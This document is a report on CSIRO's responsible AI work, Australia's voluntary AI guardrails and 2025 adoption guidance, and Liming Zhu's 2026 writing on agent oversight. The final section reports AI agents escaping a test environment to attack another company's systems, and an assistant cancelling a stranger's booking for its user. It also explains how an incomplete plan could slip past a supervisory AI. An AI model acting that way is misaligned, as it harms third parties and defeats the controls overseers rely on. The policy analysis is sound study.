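A known use shows that somebody has adopted a practice, but not that the practice prevented any harm, and even a popular practice may be useless. Zhu and his colleagues did not claim otherwise. They wrote in 2023 that they planned to validate the catalogue's "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects.

The chatbot paper was a first step. It went through chatbot development from planning to monitoring, identified risks at each stage and matched patterns to them. For example, it matched the risk of biased training questions with a diverse team and data requirements that cover the data's whole life cycle. This shows that the catalogue has relevant patterns for every stage, but the paper does not compare a chatbot built with the patterns to one built without them.

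This weakness is common in the field. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers mostly tested whether people could use the tools, and that only four of the publications it reviewed directly discussed whether the tools were effective. A team can find a workshop guide clear and pleasant to use but still build the same system it would have built without it.

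The home page of CSIRO's online *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* lists the group's later papers up to 2025. They include question banks for assessing risk, architectures and further patterns, but none has a title indicating a trial of whether the patterns reduce harm. CSIRO has also mapped the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This mapping may help companies work through the rules, but it is not evidence that the patterns reduce harm.

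### Foundation models and agents

The group kept extending its work as the technology changed. Zhu's CSIRO profile lists the 2023 book *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, which Lu and Zhu wrote with Whittle and Xu. It also lists a 2024 paper that sets out a standard design for systems built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper won *IEEE Software*'s best paper award. A second book, *Engineering AI Systems*, followed in 2025.

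*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024, with Zhu among the co-authors) describes 16 patterns for AI agents. It covers only agents that take a broad goal from a user and work out the intermediate goals themselves, not programs that follow fixed rules on someone's behalf. Such agents make the specification problem from Zhu's 2021 chapter harder, because the people who deploy an agent have not chosen all the goals it will pursue. They also make the mode switcher harder to use. A person can review one recommendation about one patient, but an agent may take many steps before anyone reviews them, and some, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

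*Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) names catalogues by Lu and colleagues among several notable efforts, but proposes a different way to organise the field. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents 28 patterns and describes the number as a judgement call, since some patterns could be split and others merged. The number in the CSIRO catalogue is also a judgement call, since its mode switcher began in 2021 as two patterns, one for turning the AI off and one for moving it from deciding to suggesting.

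## From research to advice for business and government

The pattern catalogue gave development teams far more detail than the eight principles, but a company had to know about it and want to use it. Reaching businesses became the job of the National AI Centre, a government body first hosted by CSIRO and now part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### The think tanks

The centre set up three think tanks in August 2022. *Think Tanks to create paths to responsible and inclusive AI in business* (Trend, 2022) reports that the centre worried most about how slowly Australian businesses were adopting AI. Small firms had told the centre that they wanted to use AI but needed more support.

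Aurelie Jacquet, a consultant on responsible AI at Data61, led the AI at Scale Think Tank, which was to help businesses move AI from pilot projects into full production. Didar Zowghi led a think tank on diversity and inclusion. Judy Slatyer, a former chief executive of the Australian Red Cross, led the Responsible AI Think Tank, which was to deliver "gold standard principles, tools, and practices" that businesses could use. Zowghi and Slatyer also held posts at Data61.

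Zhu was one of 19 members under Slatyer. The others included the human rights commissioner, the head of CEDA, and staff from Google, IBM, Commonwealth Bank and IAG. Commonwealth Bank and IAG had already tested the principles in the government's pilot.

A successor, the Responsible AI at Scale Think Tank, combined Jacquet's task with Slatyer's. Slatyer chaired it, and it first met in September 2023, according to CSIRO's *NAIC Think Tanks*. Zhu belonged to this group too, according to the OECD's biography, *Liming Zhu*, and the author's note to his CEDA article.

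It is hard to tell what the successor think tank produced. CSIRO promises practical pathways and tools on its page but lists no finished ones. The clearest evidence of the think tank's work is in the acknowledgements of the 2024 AI safety standard, where the government thanks it and nine other partners for guidance and input during consultation. The acknowledgements do not describe its advice or credit any of it to Zhu.

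### Ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published that standard, the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), on 5 September 2024. It consists of ten "guardrails", or instructions about matters such as accountability, testing and record-keeping. Most of its advice is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. Deployers had told the government they needed the most help. Advice for developers was to follow in the next version.

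The government was also considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The first nine voluntary guardrails closely matched that proposal. By its own account, the voluntary standard set expectations for future legislation, which gave companies a practical reason to comply early. The tenth mandatory guardrail would require conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the rules, while the tenth voluntary one was for organisations to engage with the people their systems affect.

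The standard also addressed a complaint from the company pilot that buyers of AI depended on vendors for information. It added procurement advice so that buyers could write the guardrails into their contracts.

One of its examples follows a company called ManufaxCo as it installs a system that watches warehouses for safety hazards. The pilot goes badly because the lighting, camera angles and equipment differ from those in the training data, and the voice recognition works poorly with some workers' accents. ManufaxCo gets new data and changes its voice supplier. A month after release, monitoring reveals a badly calibrated camera. Later the warehouses bring in new machinery, and the system misses hazards that were not in its training data. Workers have several near misses before the developers update the data and test again.

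Zhu and colleagues had called for this kind of continued validation in 2021. The example is a little too neat, since every fault is found in time and the person responsible always acts on it. But it shows a manager what monitoring involves much better than the 2019 principle on reliability does.

### What Zhu contributed

According to CSIRO's staff profile, Zhu contributed to the standard, but the standard's acknowledgements do not show how. They thank organisations and public offices and name only one person, Kendra Vant, who reviewed the draft and had sat on Slatyer's 2022 think tank. Data61 appears with the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute as a partner that helped create the standard. Zhu could have contributed through Data61, the think tank or both. The profile is reasonable evidence that he took part, but it does not connect him with any particular guardrail.

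Zhu's profile lists his contributions to AI standards at ISO, the international standards body, and his role as Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the science on the risks of advanced AI. He also chaired Standards Australia's blockchain committee from 2016 to 2024 and contributed to its committee on AI trustworthiness. He joined an OECD expert group on AI risks and accountability.

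These roles matter because the Australian government wanted its advice to match international practice. The 2024 standard cites ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, dozens of times. But the biographies list memberships without identifying any text that Zhu wrote or changed.

### Six practices

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* reduced the ten guardrails to six practices on 21 October 2025. It has a short version, called Foundations, for small businesses and other beginners, and a longer one for technical staff and governance specialists that covers developers as well as deployers. The table matches each guardrail with the practice that now covers most of its subject.

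| Guardrail, 2024 | Main practice, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up an accountability process | 1. Decide who is accountable |
| 2. Set up a risk management process | 3. Measure and manage risks |
| 3. Protect systems and govern data | 5. Test and monitor |
| 4. Test systems, then monitor them in use | 5. Test and monitor |
| 5. Enable human control or intervention | 6. Maintain human control |
| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content | 4. Share essential information |
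| 7. Let affected people challenge use or outcomes | 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | 4. Share essential information |
| 9. Keep records that outsiders can check | 4. Share essential information |
| 10. Engage stakeholders | 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly |

The longer version, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), explains that most industry stakeholders wanted something simpler and easier to act on. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. Zhu's group had started from the same gap between agreement and practice in 2021. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, which have few people to spare for governance.

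More than 160 organisations took part in consultations on the longer version, according to the National AI Centre's *Acknowledgements*. Data61's Privacy Technology Group led the work on transparency and explainability, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*. CSIRO claims a larger role in *How CSIRO is guiding Australia's responsible AI adoption*, where it says it developed the guidance with the centre for organisations and professionals new to AI. That description fits Foundations, but the *Acknowledgements* credit Gradient Institute and the centre with writing it. Zhu headed Data61 for part of 2025 and 2026, but none of these credits names him.

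The clearest link to the group's research is in the glossary. Its definition of responsible AI is adapted from "Qinghua et al.", probably Qinghua Lu cited by first name. The glossary also distinguishes trust, how far people are persuaded that a system will behave as intended, from trustworthiness, a system's verifiable ability to meet expectations. Zhu and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 2021, although the guidance takes its definitions mainly from ISO.

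Like the 2021 chapter, the guidance treats building trust as a goal, but its instruction to tell users about a system's limitations could also reduce trust that is too high. The guidance also tells developers to report risks in formats such as model cards and data sheets, which Zhu cited in 2023 as examples of checklists that can mislead.

### Where the eight principles stand

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now describes the principles in the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and governments. On the same page, updated on 2 December 2025, it says the new guidance "evolves" both the guardrails and the principles. But the National AI Centre said when announcing the guidance that it "remains aligned" with the principles. Both statements can be true if the principles now serve as background. Businesses looking for current instructions can find them in the six practices.

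That arrangement continued in 2026. On 7 May, *A new front door for AI in Australia* (Hickin, 2026) introduced a government website for AI advice. In *Essential AI practices*, on that site, the National AI Centre presents the practices as the government's guidance for responsible use and repeats that they align with the principles.

Public agencies still make more active use of the principles. The National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement 2026* (2026) says that the principles guide its approach. The Department of Finance's *Implementing Australia’s AI Ethics Principles in government* uses them as headings for more specific duties, such as obeying privacy law and protecting personal information. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the principles, but its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* aligns the department's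 own use of AI with the six practices instead.

The guidance aligns with the principles, but not everything in them became an instruction. Under the first principle, AI should benefit the environment, yet the guidance tells organisations to assess harm to people, groups and the structures of society. It mentions the environment mainly in its definition of an impact assessment and in a reminder about an organisation's existing commitments. Teams must consider the consequences of not deploying a system, but they do not have to show that its benefits exceed its harms, which the 2019 draft would have required.

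### Contestability as an instruction

The 2019 principle called for a timely way to challenge systems that have a significant impact. The 2024 standard made contestability a separate guardrail and dropped the word "significant", so anyone affected could bring a challenge. The 2025 guidance has no separate heading for contestability and puts most of the instructions on it in the second practice.

Those instructions are much more specific than the principle. An organisation must make someone accountable for overseeing challenges and requests for redress. It must also set up a process through which people can raise a concern and get a response, and work out what those people need to use it. Developers must build into the system a way for people to understand, challenge and appeal a decision. The organisation then reviews the challenges for signs of a wider fault. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues also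 paired a feature in the system with a procedure and staff to run it.

Other parts of the principle became weaker. The guidance says users should be able to raise a challenge at the appropriate time while they interact with a system, but it sets no time limit for deciding a complaint. The department's explanation of the principle called for access to the information an algorithm used and the inferences it drew, while the guidance says systems should be explainable "wherever possible". Staff who review complaints must be able to start a redress process, but only "where there is an obligation to do so".

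Under this guidance, a Houston teacher would have had someone to complain to and could have expected an answer. Checking the rating would still have been difficult. Developers should share technical details with the organisations that deploy their systems, but they may protect commercially sensitive information. Houston's vendor could have withheld its algorithm on that ground.

Companies that followed the 2024 standard may also have trouble finding the new instructions. The guidance includes a table that matches old clauses with new ones, but four of its five entries for the contestability guardrail point to clauses that do not exist, such as 2.3.1a and 2.4.2. The authors probably renumbered the text without updating the table.

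The guidance is voluntary, so a person with a complaint may get more help from the law. According to the guidance, new transparency provisions in privacy law will apply to some automated decisions from 10 December 2026. People need to know that a machine made a decision before they can challenge it, but knowing this does not give them a right of appeal.

### Who should control the supervisor

By 2026 Zhu was writing about systems that act with much less human involvement than a crop forecast. *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), which CSIRO published on 17 August, compares AI agents to genies that grant wishes in ways nobody wanted. In one incident it describes, agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and attacked another company's systems to look for the answers. In another, a personal assistant cancelled a stranger's gym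 booking to move its user up a waiting list. In a third, testers told agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems.

Zhu argues that more rules would help, but that nobody can predict every route an agent might find, and that an agent can follow a rule only if it can recognise when the rule applies. Safeguards can also misclassify a situation. After the first incident, safety filters on other AI models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

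Zhu then discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a supervisory AI that pursues no goals of its own. It would estimate what is true and what a proposed action might lead to, and act as a guardrail around other agents. The proposal is attractive because a bad plan is easier to recognise than to predict. Few people would think to forbid an assistant from cancelling a stranger's booking, but the supervisor could stop the assistant if its plan included this step. But the method depends on the plan being complete. If the assistant wrote only that it would improve its user's place on the list, the supervisor would have no grounds to stop it.

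An AI supervisor can also be wrong, so Zhu concludes that alignment cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy. In a CSIRO article, Zhu proposes combining AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. CSIRO is working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on part of this problem.

Using several checks is more effective when they fail in different ways. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and each of two checks misses 10% of them. If the misses are unrelated, about 10 actions get past both. If both checks rely on similar models and miss the same actions, 100 get through, as many as with one check. The variety in Zhu's list is therefore important, because a software limit on spending is unlikely to fail for the same reason as an AI supervisor.

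Much of this follows from Zhu's position in 2021, when the chapter argued that nobody can fully specify an AI system's goals and that teams must keep monitoring it after release. The chapter also defined trustworthiness as a probability, so a trustworthy system can still fail. An agent that behaves as people want in 999 of every 1,000 actions has about a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 actions, if the failures are independent. That record would be excellent for a crop forecaster, but an agent that can attack another company's computers would need controls to prevent it from doing so.

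In 2021 Zhu and colleagues wanted stakeholders to help decide when a system needed checking, and they recommended third parties who could examine it for the public. In 2026 Zhu's question changed to whether an AI system's supervision should be controlled by its maker or by the organisation or country responsible for the outcome. Zhu argues that organisations and countries may need to govern the supervisory systems themselves rather than leave them to an overseas provider.

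The blocked investigation supports this view, because the company under attack knew what it was doing but the makers' filters did not recognise its purpose. But local control also lets a careless organisation loosen a safeguard that the maker set for good reason, and many deployers know far less about a model than its developer does. Zhu does not explain who would check them. The government's 2025 guidance makes every organisation responsible for oversight but gives developers the job of building the means to intervene. A deployer would therefore still depend on its supplier for the control Zhu describes.

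Neither the guidance nor the article helps the stranger who lost the gym booking much. The guidance covers the responsibilities of organisations but not individuals, so it does not require the assistant's owner to hear a complaint. Zhu's article discusses who can stop an agent, but not how someone the agent has already harmed could get a decision reversed.
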